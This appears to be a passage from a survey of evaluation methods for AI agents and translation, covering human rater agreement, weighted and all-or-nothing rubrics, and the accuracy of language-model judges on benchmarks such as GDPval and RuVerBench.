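On the 70 language pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other for 25 pairs, and significantly worse for 7. But 20 of the 25 were pairs without English, where the human raters agreed least. With ESA, Gemini did significantly better in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, and significantly worse in 20. Almaghout and colleagues warn against replacing people with a model because it beat a weak human baseline. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, and three of them ran with little or no reasoning, so a newer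 model might do better, but agreement between people would still be low.

Models can help find bad human ratings. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human MQM scores agreed only about as well as random scores would, or worse. Gemini's scores agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in the round with lower agreement.

### What GDPval's 71 percent means

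In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues have raters choose between an agent's deliverable and a professional's, or declare a tie. Agreement between two raters counts as 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they prefer different deliverables, and 0.5 if only one declares a tie. Agreement averages 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5.

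The five-point gap is more significant than it looks because two raters tossing coins would agree half the time. If verdicts split evenly and nobody calls a tie, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42 between experts and (0.657 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.31 between the grader and an expert. The grader's agreement with an expert, beyond chance, is therefore about three-quarters of the agreement between experts.

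With the same raw percentages, a more lopsided split leaves less agreement to explain.

| Verdicts for the professional / the agent | Agreement expected by chance | Two experts, corrected | Grader and expert, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 60% / 40% | 52% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 70% / 30% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 80% / 20% | 68% | 0.09 | −0.07 |

The even split is a fair approximation for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, but weaker models lost most of their comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weaker models, because experts could more easily tell their work from a professional's. Part of that higher agreement is due to chance, since chance agreement rises when one side nearly always wins. An exact correction for chance would therefore have to use each model's own split.

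The GDPval paper calls Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" because the three possible scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha exist for such scores. Weighted kappa compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. GDPval's formula already gives the first, since an agreement of 0.708 is an average disagreement of 0.292. The second can be calculated from how often raters gave each verdict. Accounting for ties would probably change the corrected values little. If 40 percent of verdicts favored each side and 20 percent were ties, chance agreement would be 52 percent and the corrected values would be 0.39 and 0.29.

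### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things from a report, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which. If every GDPval comparison has a right answer, the right answers split evenly, and experts make mistakes independently of one another, then 70.8 percent agreement means that each expert is right about 82 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three experts would be right about 92 percent of the time. If the experts instead want different things from a report, the vote shows only which preference was more common among the three.

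Many disagreements arise because one rater overlooks something. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed completed sets of MQM error marks. Those who reviewed their own marks deleted about a tenth of them but added 30 percent more in Chinese-English and 41 percent more in English-German, so they had missed errors more often than they had marked false ones. Reviewing also increased agreement between separate groups of raters. Before the review, two English-German raters agreed 57 percent of the time on whether one translation was better than another or equally good. After both sides had reviewed their own marks or a colleague's, they agreed 66 percent of the time.

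Hiring more raters helps because independent mistakes average out. Another remedy is to grade two pieces of work together. According to Almaghout and colleagues, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found that raters agreed more on which translation was better, and marked errors more consistently, when they marked two translations side by side.

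Adding more raters does not help if they all make the same mistake. Three managers who never open the sales file will all pass the flawed memo, which reports 31 percent growth, and so will agree perfectly. The managers need training, or an instruction to recalculate the main figure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that better grading methods are not enough without skilled linguists to apply them.

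A second rater who sees the first rater's marks may also accept them without checking. Riley and colleagues tested this by planting false error marks. Reviewers left 13 percent unchanged in Chinese-English translation and 25 percent in English-German, and one reviewer left 79 percent. If raters see each other's grades, high agreement may partly reflect deference.

**Unclear instructions.** Careful raters can also disagree because they interpret the task differently. If the purpose of the sales memo is unclear from the request, one manager may grade it as advice on prices and another as advice on which customers to call. Adding more managers would measure this disagreement more precisely, but someone has to rewrite the request or the grading instructions to remove it. Experts rated about 8 percent of GDPval's public tasks as underspecified, so unclear instructions probably explain some of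 the disagreement there, but not most of it.

Human raters can agree closely when they have a clear rule. In the WMT 2025 data, about 60 percent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions told raters to give a translation in the wrong variety a zero. Almaghout and colleagues found that human raters did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models rating the translations had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, so their alpha with the human raters was negative. The high human alpha shows that people can apply a simple rule, but it doesn't show whether they agree about finer points of Egyptian Arabic.

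Vague categories cause similar trouble. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks that crowd workers had made on short computer-written texts such as weather forecasts. Although the workers had passed a qualifying test, the team considered only 45 percent of the marks correct and 29 percent wrong. In another 16 percent, the worker had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Clearer definitions could prevent many of these category errors. The marks judged wrong are more likely to be rater mistakes, which better raters or more time could reduce.

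Graders can reasonably disagree even when they all read carefully and understand the task. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) shows four Czech translations of an easy passage from WMT 2026. Human scores ranged from 70 to 100, although most of the marked errors were matters of taste. An automatic metric gave its highest score to the translation that humans scored lowest. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues ask what it would mean for such a translation to be 90 percent correct.

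With the sales memos, one competent manager may prefer the memo that warns about volume, and another the memo that lists lost customers. Adding raters can help estimate how many managers prefer each memo, but it can't show that either preference is wrong. Training all the managers to put growth first can make them agree, which raises reliability but lowers validity if the managers who use such memos still want different things. For this kind of disagreement, a benchmark should report the share of raters who gave each verdict.

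Researchers can partly separate the causes of disagreement by asking raters to grade the same work again. In the 2007 WMT round, raters who ranked the same translations twice had a kappa of 0.62 with their own earlier rankings, compared with 0.37 between different raters. Carelessness and indecision explain part of the disagreement, since a settled difference in taste would not make people contradict themselves. Having raters discuss the instructions and grade again can then show how much of the disagreement was misunderstanding. Discussion does not always resolve it, however, as Im's two annotators had a kappa of only 0.31 after aligning their criteria.

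### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A grader can agree with human experts more often than the experts agree with each other, so agreement among experts is not the upper limit that developers often take it to be. In the calculation for GDPval, experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time. If each expert is right 82 percent of the time, a grader that is always right will agree with a single expert 82 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, the actual grader's 65.7 percent agreement with experts means that it is right about 74 percent of the time.

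Automatic translation metrics have already surpassed the level of agreement between human raters. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used seven WMT test sets that several groups of people had graded. They treated one group's MQM ratings as correct, then ranked the other groups and the automatic metrics by how well they matched those ratings. No rater contributed to more than one group, because overlap would have inflated the human results.

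In the 2020 data, people using MQM ranked first, sometimes tied with metrics. In 2023 and 2024, most human groups ranked below several metrics. For English to Spanish in 2024, people using ESA scored 80.1 percent at ranking whole systems, while CometKiwi-XXL, a metric that uses no reference translation, scored 86.1 percent. At ranking translations of the same segment, the people scored 63.8 percent and the best metric scored 69.2 percent.

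Proietti and colleagues doubt that this makes the metrics better judges than people. Their measure for single segments may favour metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who use a limited set of values. Some human ratings may have been poor. In the 2023 English-German test, most human groups ranked no higher than simple metrics such as BLEU, though that test had only 145 segments. The translations may also have been too easy to grade, since a metric that judges only fluency did as well as people using ESA on one test set.

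The most serious doubt is about the ratings used as the correct answer, because a metric trained on similar ratings can learn those raters' habits, such as how severely they punish awkward wording. It will then match their ratings better than an equally good human judge with different habits. For example, if the managers who set the standard for sales memos all like charts, a grader that rewards charts may rank above a careful analyst.

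A grader that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other may be more accurate than a single expert, or may only share the experts' preferences. Comparing it with a consensus of several experts reduces the effect of individual mistakes and habits, but not of preferences they all share. Proietti and colleagues recommend such a consensus, along with harder test sets and texts unlike those the metrics were trained on. A planted error, such as the unconverted currency in the flawed memo, is an even firmer test because the right answer is known without asking any rater.

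## Rubrics: dividing quality into criteria

Raters who compare two whole deliverables have to combine accuracy, usefulness and presentation into one verdict, and different raters often weigh these differently. A rubric replaces that verdict with a list of smaller questions, such as whether a memo converts all prices to one currency. Translation researchers also divide quality into parts, using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), but its error categories apply to any text. Agent benchmarks usually need a new list for every task, because a sales memo and a floor plan have few criteria in common.

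### From an expert's list to a score

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents research open-ended questions and write long reports. One expert drafts each request and its rubric items, a second revises them with the first until both are satisfied, and a third makes final changes. The experts give each item a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark what a report must contain, lower positive weights mark extras, and negative weights mark faults, such as false statements.

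A grader then checks each item against the deliverable. Let w_i be the weight of item i, and let m_i be 1 if the deliverable meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted score is

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k) / W₊,

where W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. A deliverable "meets" a negative item by containing the fault, so enough faults can push the score below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software package for rubric grading, raise negative scores to zero.

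The alternative is to require every item:

pass = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_k.

The product is 1 only if every m_i is 1, so rubric writers have to word faults as things to avoid, such as "does not overwrite the original file". *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, uses this rule for correctness and safety items.

Requiring a deliverable to meet every item is much stricter than requiring a high weighted score. If an agent has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each of 20 equally weighted items, its weighted score averages 95 percent, but it meets all 20 items on only about 36 percent of tasks (0.95²⁰). Grading mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly fails 2 percent of the items a deliverable meets will reject about a third of flawless deliverables.

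Some benchmarks combine the two rules. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), work must satisfy the "blockers" to pass, and only the other items count toward its quality score. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, a critical error caps the total score.

### Six items for the sales memo

Suppose that the analyst who wrote the revenue memo also writes the rubric, and that the revenue, volume and flawed memos all explain how they treat returns and recommend an action.

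| Item | Weight | Revenue memo | Volume memo | Flawed memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each duplicated order only once | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Converts all prices to one currency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how it treated returns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States that revenue rose by 6 percent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends an action that follows from its figures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a growth figure that the cleaned data contradict | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
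| Score | | 15/15 = 100% | 11/15 = 73% | 4/15 = 27% |

The volume memo loses 4 points only because its author counted units instead of revenue. Its figures imply the expected answer, since 3 percent fewer units at 9 percent higher prices gives 0.97 × 1.09 ≈ 1.06, or about 6 percent more revenue. A strict judge would still mark the fourth item as failed because the memo never states that number. If the benchmark requires every item, the volume memo fails along with the flawed one.

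A better fourth item would be "States how sales changed, names the measure and gives a figure that the cleaned data support". The volume memo would then get full marks, and the flawed memo would still fail the item.

The flawed memo's score shows two other problems. Its author forgot to convert the second currency and lost 11 points for that one mistake, under three items. *AgenticFinBench* avoids this by deducting points for each error only once. The memo also earned 3 points for a recommendation that follows from a false figure. In their survey of research on rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a plain weighted sum treats items as independent even when one is a prerequisite for another.

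### How three benchmarks use rubrics

*PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent a research paper on AI and asks for code that reproduces the paper's results. The agent doesn't see the rubric and may not use the original code. The rubric is a tree that starts with the whole task and divides it into increasingly specific requirements. The grader passes or fails only the leaves, which are the requirements that aren't divided further. Every other requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

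For example, if one experiment carries 40 percent of the total weight, and preparing the data correctly carries 25 percent of that experiment, then that leaf accounts for 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent of the score. Splitting an experiment into more items doesn't increase its share of the score, because the items in the tree divide the weight already assigned to the experiment.

The benchmark covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, according to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that the scientists who wrote those papers helped develop the rubrics. These scientists are well placed to know which steps their results depend on. They also have a published result to work from, unlike someone writing a rubric for a sales memo.

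ResearchRubrics has 2,593 rubric items for 101 requests and took over 2,800 hours to make, or about 28 hours per request. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks. These experts worked only on subjects they were familiar with. The reviewers could therefore catch unclear items more easily than mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

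Sharma and colleagues also compared two scales for judging an item. On the two-level scale, a report either meets the item or doesn't. The three-level scale adds "partially satisfied", which counts for half the item's weight. The last row of the table gives the agreement between three judges and human annotators as macro F1, which is F1 averaged over the possible answers.

| | Two levels | Three levels |
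|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.7% | 56.6% |
| Agreement with human annotators | 0.72–0.76 | 0.53–0.57 |

Part of the fall in agreement is expected, because three possible answers leave more room to disagree than two. But the extra level didn't separate the systems any better. The gap between first and last place was 12.8 points with two levels and 11.1 with three. The ranking stayed the same, though only three systems were compared.

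Partial credit can also lower a score. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a report meets an item worth 5 points, fails one worth 3, and partly commits a fault worth −4. It gets 5 points on the two-level scale, which ignores the partial fault, and 3 on the three-level scale.

In APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, a judge checks whether the deliverable contains the facts listed in the rubric. *ShellBench* describes a similar judge, which opens the agent's file or application, grades one item at a time and never sees the reference answer. An attempt doesn't pass if the judge finds any item ambiguous, even if no item fails. Hiding the reference stops the judge from marking down every difference from it, but an item such as "States that revenue rose by 6 percent" still ties the grade to choices made in the reference.

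### How rubrics fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RIFT, a classification of faults in rubrics. A language model proposed categories based on experts' written criticisms of real rubrics, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds and 85 rubrics. The table lists the nine faults in plain words, with examples from the sales task.

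| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "The analysis is insightful" |
| Nothing to check against | "The growth figure is correct", with no figure or method given |
| Several requirements in one item | "Cleans the data, explains the results and writes clearly" |
| Missing item | No item about what to do next, though the request asks for it |
| Too rigid | "States that revenue rose by 6 percent" |
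| Redundant items | "Converts all prices" and "Uses one currency throughout" |
| Easy to game | "Contains at least ten figures" |
| Wrong objective | "Cites academic research" |
| Weights out of proportion | 5 points for clear headings, 1 for the recommendation |

Making a vague rubric item more precise can cause it to penalise good work. ResearchRubrics includes a task that asks for a report on whether social media has done more good than harm. An early version of one item asked for "a few key areas" of impact, and the final version asks for at least five. Two judges will agree more often about the final version, but a report that analyses four areas in depth now loses 5 points. Adding examples is a less restrictive way to clarify an item, and in ResearchRubrics it raised agreement between judges and people by 0.01 to 0.04.

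Missing rubric items are hard to spot before anyone has attempted the task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a sales workbook. One agent writes formulas and another pastes the same numbers as fixed values. A rubric that checks only the totals scores them equally, but the pasted numbers won't update when someone edits the data. The rubric's writer may not think to check for formulas until an agent pastes fixed values.

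Hasanbeig and colleagues try a rubric out on several different solutions before using it. If sound solutions fail an item, the item is probably unfair. If solutions differ in a way that matters and no item covers the difference, the rubric is probably missing an item. An item that every solution passes may be useless, but it may also be a safety check that competent agents ought to pass.

Weights usually come from somebody's judgement. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, gives three groups of criteria 50, 35 and 15 percent of the score because experts thought those shares reflected what users care about. Aich and colleagues tested the weights in 60 rubrics that experts had written for GDPval and for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weight with importance, the heavier items tended to be less essential. On average,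 a deliverable could fail the essential item with the lowest weight and still keep 95 percent of its score.

However, Aich and colleagues used GPT-5.5, not people, to decide which items were essential. They had the model play five specialists for each task, such as a paramedic and a cardiologist, and counted the votes. The result shows that the experts' weights often conflict with one model's opinion, and either could be wrong. The 95 percent figure is less open to doubt because it follows from spreading the points over a long list, even if the model misjudged some items.

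### Would another expert's rubric give the same ranking?

The direct test would be to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same task, then score the same deliverables with each rubric. None of the studies discussed here did this. The reviewers for ResearchRubrics revised a shared draft, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would have written alone.

Weights can change a ranking when neither deliverable is better on every item. If the revenue memo had no recommendation, it would score 12 out of 15, ahead of the volume memo's 11. If the weights of the fourth and fifth items were then swapped, so that the 6 percent figure earned 3 points and the recommendation 4, the volume memo would lead by 12 to 11.

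Changing a rubric's items can double the apparent gap between models. *RubricCraft* scored the same spreadsheets from three models with two different rubrics for each task. The best and worst models' average scores were 4.9 points apart with one set of rubrics and 10.2 points apart with the other.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers and GPT-5.4 use rubrics to grade legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Removing all the negative items from the rubrics made little difference to how well the lawyers' scores matched the intended order. It substantially improved the match for GPT-5.4, whose deductions had been cancelling out the extra points that better work earned.

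In other cases, a new rubric barely changes the scores. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had judges score mathematical proofs under a general rubric and under one that penalised methods too advanced for the course. GPT-5.2 Pro's average score for Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 under the second rubric, and the other judges' scores followed much the same pattern. This suggests that the judges largely ignored the rubrics and applied their own standards for a good proof.

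Even with a fixed rubric, the ranking of agents can change with the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch scored research agents on 65 questions using 931 existing rubric items. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Gemini's agent was significantly better than OpenAI's. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the difference was not significant, and in the benchmark's original results, which used an older judge, OpenAI's agent was slightly ahead. All three judges ranked Grok's agent last. Large gaps seem to persist when the judge changes, but a lead of a few points may depend on who wrote the rubric items and which judge applied them.

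### Rubrics written by language models

Human rubrics take 28 hours per request, so benchmark builders increasingly have a language model write them. In *AgenticFinBench*, a model drafts the rubric from the question alone and then reviews its own draft. Neither step uses any agent's answer, so the rubric can't favour one.

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested the idea with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for judging summaries, conversations and answers to instructions, then applied them. Between 20 and 100 percent of a model's distinct criteria matched a criterion that people had written, depending on the model and the dataset. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently, but agreement between models was limited. A team that chooses a model to write its rubrics is therefore also choosing a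 definition of quality. The models are old and the texts were short, so the gaps may be smaller now.

Later work also favours rubrics written by people. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics models wrote unaided were sensible but generic, and *RubricBench* (2026), which has 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with expert rubrics, reports a substantial gap between human and model rubrics. A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent of the time with a carelessly generated one. In ResearchRubrics, having a model elaborate on human-written rubric items lowered agreement with people on the two-level scale from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

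A model can write more specific rubric items if it first inspects the files the agent will work on. For a coding task, it could read the repository, notice that the project documents every new command in a certain folder, and add an item that checks for this documentation. But it could mistake the way the code happens to be organised for a requirement, and penalise an agent that reorganises it sensibly.

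Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this approach on spreadsheets. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a basic rubric for each of 259 tasks after reading the request and inspecting the workbook. The team's own system wrote rubrics also using the changes that the reference solution had made to the workbook. The same judge applied both kinds of rubric. Of 312 spreadsheets that matched the reference in fewer than 80 percent of the relevant cells, the judge passed 42.6 percent with the basic rubrics and 29.5 percent with the better-informed ones. Of 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own checker accepted, the judge failed 2.6 percent with the basic rubrics and none with the others.

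The basic rubrics passed between two-fifths and half of the bad work. Knowing one solution probably helped the team's own system, but that system also had more detailed instructions for writing rubrics. Knowing a solution can make a rubric rigid, but it didn't in one task where an agent replaced a typed-in number with a link to another cell that held the same value. The benchmark's checker counted this as an error, while the team's rubric accepted any equivalent link.

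The reference solution can also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues revised their rubrics after comparing solutions from three different models. AI reviewers examined 19 of the changes, judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful, and found errors in the reference solution for 11 of the 19 tasks. Comparing solutions can reveal an unfair rubric item but not a mistake that every solution shares, and one kind of harmful change was to accept a mistake that all three models had made.

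### Rubric or overall judgement

The strongest argument for rubrics is that people can inspect them. An agent's developer can see which items it failed and dispute an unfair one. A benchmark builder can measure agreement item by item, which reveals differences that an overall score would hide. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their two judges disagreed on 28 percent of the items about critical analysis but only 14 to 15 percent of those about listing things or covering them in depth.

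Rubrics also give partial credit, which matters for long tasks. The spreadsheet benchmark's checker requires every relevant cell to match. It failed 42.6 percent of the spreadsheets with at least 95 percent of those cells right, while the better-informed rubrics failed 2.4 percent. On 225 of the 259 tasks, the checker gave all three models the same result. Both sets of rubrics separated the best model from the worst by at least 12.5 points on about 44 percent of tasks.

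The evidence against rubrics comes mainly from *JudgmentBench*. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers to grade work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three versions for each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Each lawyer used an expert-written rubric for some tasks and side-by-side comparison for others. When comparing, the lawyers preferred the version intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. When using rubrics, they scored it higher only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with a rubric took 4.7.

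Pooling all the judgments on a task makes the contrast look larger. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. But with only three versions to rank, a small, consistent advantage in single judgments is enough to produce a nearly perfect correlation.

Length explains much of that advantage, since the better versions were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66 percent of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, then without it the lawyers would have chosen the better version about 56 percent of the time, close to the rubrics' 54 percent. This correction may underrate comparisons, because covering more can make a legal document both longer and better, and the rubric scores were not corrected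 for length.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, adds that the three versions differed in every respect at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect that difference. Even so, the study of the three versions exposes a weakness in rubrics, because versions of different quality got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual items. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that rubrics separate poor work from acceptable work better than they separate good work from excellent work.

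This suggests using rubric items for what the task fixes, such as converting the currency and removing duplicates, and failing any deliverable that misses one of them. A side-by-side comparison, by raters who can see the item results, is better for judging whether the manager learns more from the revenue memo or the volume memo. *SoK* offers some support for combining the methods. It cites a study of US law exams in which a judge that compared answers with each other, with a rubric available, did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

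## Language models as judges of long work

Large benchmarks have thousands of rubric items to check. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents on 600 professional assignments with 16,125 rubric items. If every agent had reached every assignment, one round of grading would have taken about 274,000 verdicts. Experts cannot read that much whenever a new model appears, so the team used a language model as the judge.

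### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually gets the original request, the work to grade, and instructions that include one or more criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two typical set-ups. For a research report, the judge reads the question, the report and one rubric item, then answers "yes" or "no" with a short justification. Its instructions are to accept different wording with the same meaning, and to answer "no" if the report covers the item only partly. For coding work, the judge reads the trajectory instead, including the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

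A judge can't reliably detect a fault when nothing it receives shows the fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faulty runs, but it flagged clean runs just as often because its input was identical for both. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Real work will not give such perfect results, because the support desk was simple and scripted. A judge that reads only the flawed sales memo has the same problem as the first judge, because nothing in the memo shows that 31 percent is wrong.

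Designers also choose how many items the judge checks per call, whether it can open files and run code, and how many times it votes. Some have it grade individual steps. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) is given only the information the agent had at the step being graded, which suits live monitoring but means it can't take into account whether the agent later repaired a mistake.

### How accurately judges check single items

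Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to test judges on 2,458 rubric items, each paired with a report or trajectory. Hired annotators and an internal group labelled every item independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4 percent of items (kappa 0.808), and the team settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Labelling took about 500 hours.

The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items the judge passes and the share of unmet items it fails. In the coding part, 83 percent of the items were met, so a judge that passed every item would be right 83 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. A token is the unit of text a model reads and is usually a little shorter than a word.

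| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best of 18 judges | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge matched the human average on reports and came within about a point of it on coding, but the hired annotators beat the judge there by more than five points. Peng and colleagues hired them from the most accurate of several professional teams they had tried out, and required them to understand Python and Linux. The comparison also slightly favours people, because any label that both human groups gave was counted as correct. If both groups made the same mistake, a judge that gave the right label would be marked wrong.

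Peng and colleagues had removed about 6 percent of the original items as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date" information with no date to measure it by. They also removed items that asked for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. These removals make the labels dependable and probably help explain why the kappa is about twice the roughly 0.4 estimated for GDPval's experts, who gave overall preferences. But the results do not show how a judge would handle a subjective item such as "The analysis is insightful".

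The judges made two main kinds of error. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence, as when GPT-5.4 passed an agent for combining similar tests although it had left other repetitive tests alone. Sometimes they added a requirement, as when Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right software filter because it did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. An agent's pass rate can therefore change when a benchmark switches between judges of similar accuracy.

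### One item or many, one vote or several

Checking several items in one call saves money because the judge reads the work only once. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On reports, the effects were mixed and mostly small. On coding trajectories, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two items per call and 35.4 points with five, and every model lost accuracy with four or five. The individual figures are noisy because the coding sample had only about 170 items, of which perhaps 30 were unmet, but the losses are too large and consistent to ignore.

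Voting means asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer. If one call gives the right answer with probability q, a majority of three gives it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If a judge grades an item correctly with probability q, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability about 0.90 when q = 0.8 and about 0.22 when q = 0.3. Voting therefore improves accuracy on items the judge usually gets right and reduces accuracy on those it usually gets wrong.

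On coding, three to five votes raised most models' scores by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and further votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the coding items, this model was wrong more often than right. A single vote was correct on 10.5 percent of those items, the majority of three on 6.5 percent, the majority of five on 4.4 percent, and the majority of nine on none. The last result is guaranteed because Peng and colleagues used the same nine votes to sort the items, but the decline from one vote to five shows how adding votes can lower accuracy when a judge is usually wrong.

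### Why repeatability is not accuracy

Im tested a judge on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench. The judge repeated its verdict on 98.2 percent of them but agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2 percent.

Random error could account for only about one of the 44 points of disagreement. The rest comes from verdicts that the judge would repeat if it read the same conversations again. To estimate the random part, suppose the judge has a usual verdict on each conversation and departs from it at random with probability e. Two readings then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 1.8 percent when e is about 0.9 percent.

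Those views were mostly too lenient. Of the 1,007 conversations that the final-state check failed, the judge passed 929. Im's hand-labelled sample of 120 conversations shows how much of this was error. The table is calculated from Im's estimates. Sensitivity is the share of correctly handled conversations that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of mishandled ones that it fails.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
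|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, the main judge | 97% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the airline or shop policy | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 26% | 100% |
| Simple rule about database changes | 97% | 50% |
| Final-state check | 80% | 84% |

The main judge graded about 58 percent of the conversations correctly, and passing every conversation would have been correct about 57 percent of the time. A simple rule that uses no language model passes a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when the task didn't. Even GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than this rule, though a sample of 120 conversations could be too small to detect a moderate difference.

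These results seem to conflict with RuVerBench, where most judges scored above 70 percent even on coding. The main judge in Im's study was weaker than nearly all of those, but GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4, so model strength doesn't fully explain the difference. Im's judges also had the harder task of deciding whether the agent had handled the whole request properly, which depends on policy conditions and on what the database should contain at the end. RuVerBench's judges checked one stated requirement against evidence they were given.

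### Long evidence

In RuVerBench, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on coding trajectories than on reports, which were about a seventh as long. GPT-5.4 lost only 2 points, while the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost more than 18. In a coding trajectory, evidence about a single item may be scattered over dozens of tool calls, and a later repair can cancel an earlier failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes the same difficulty in trajectories of hundreds of steps on a computer desktop, where the judge has to follow how the agent reached each state. Length is a likely cause of the judges' lower scores, but reports and coding trajectories differ in other ways. A cleaner test would pad the same trajectories with irrelevant steps and grade them again.

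Developers often shorten the evidence they give a judge, which can remove the part that matters. In some of Im's runs, a second model checked each database change before the agent could make it. It saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the status. The system then ended the conversation.

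More text doesn't always help, though. Im's main judge normally received shortened transcripts, and it passed all 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When given the full transcripts, it still passed 10 of them.

### Judges that can open files

A judge with tools can look for the evidence it needs. In the sales example, it could open the orders file, convert the second currency and recalculate growth. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 155 tasks that involved web search, databases and files, or office programs. For all but the web search tasks, the team restored the state the agent had left so that the judge could inspect it. Tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. For budget reasons, the team used GPT-5 mini at low effort and DeepSeek V3.2 as the judges with tools, so stronger models would probably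 do better.

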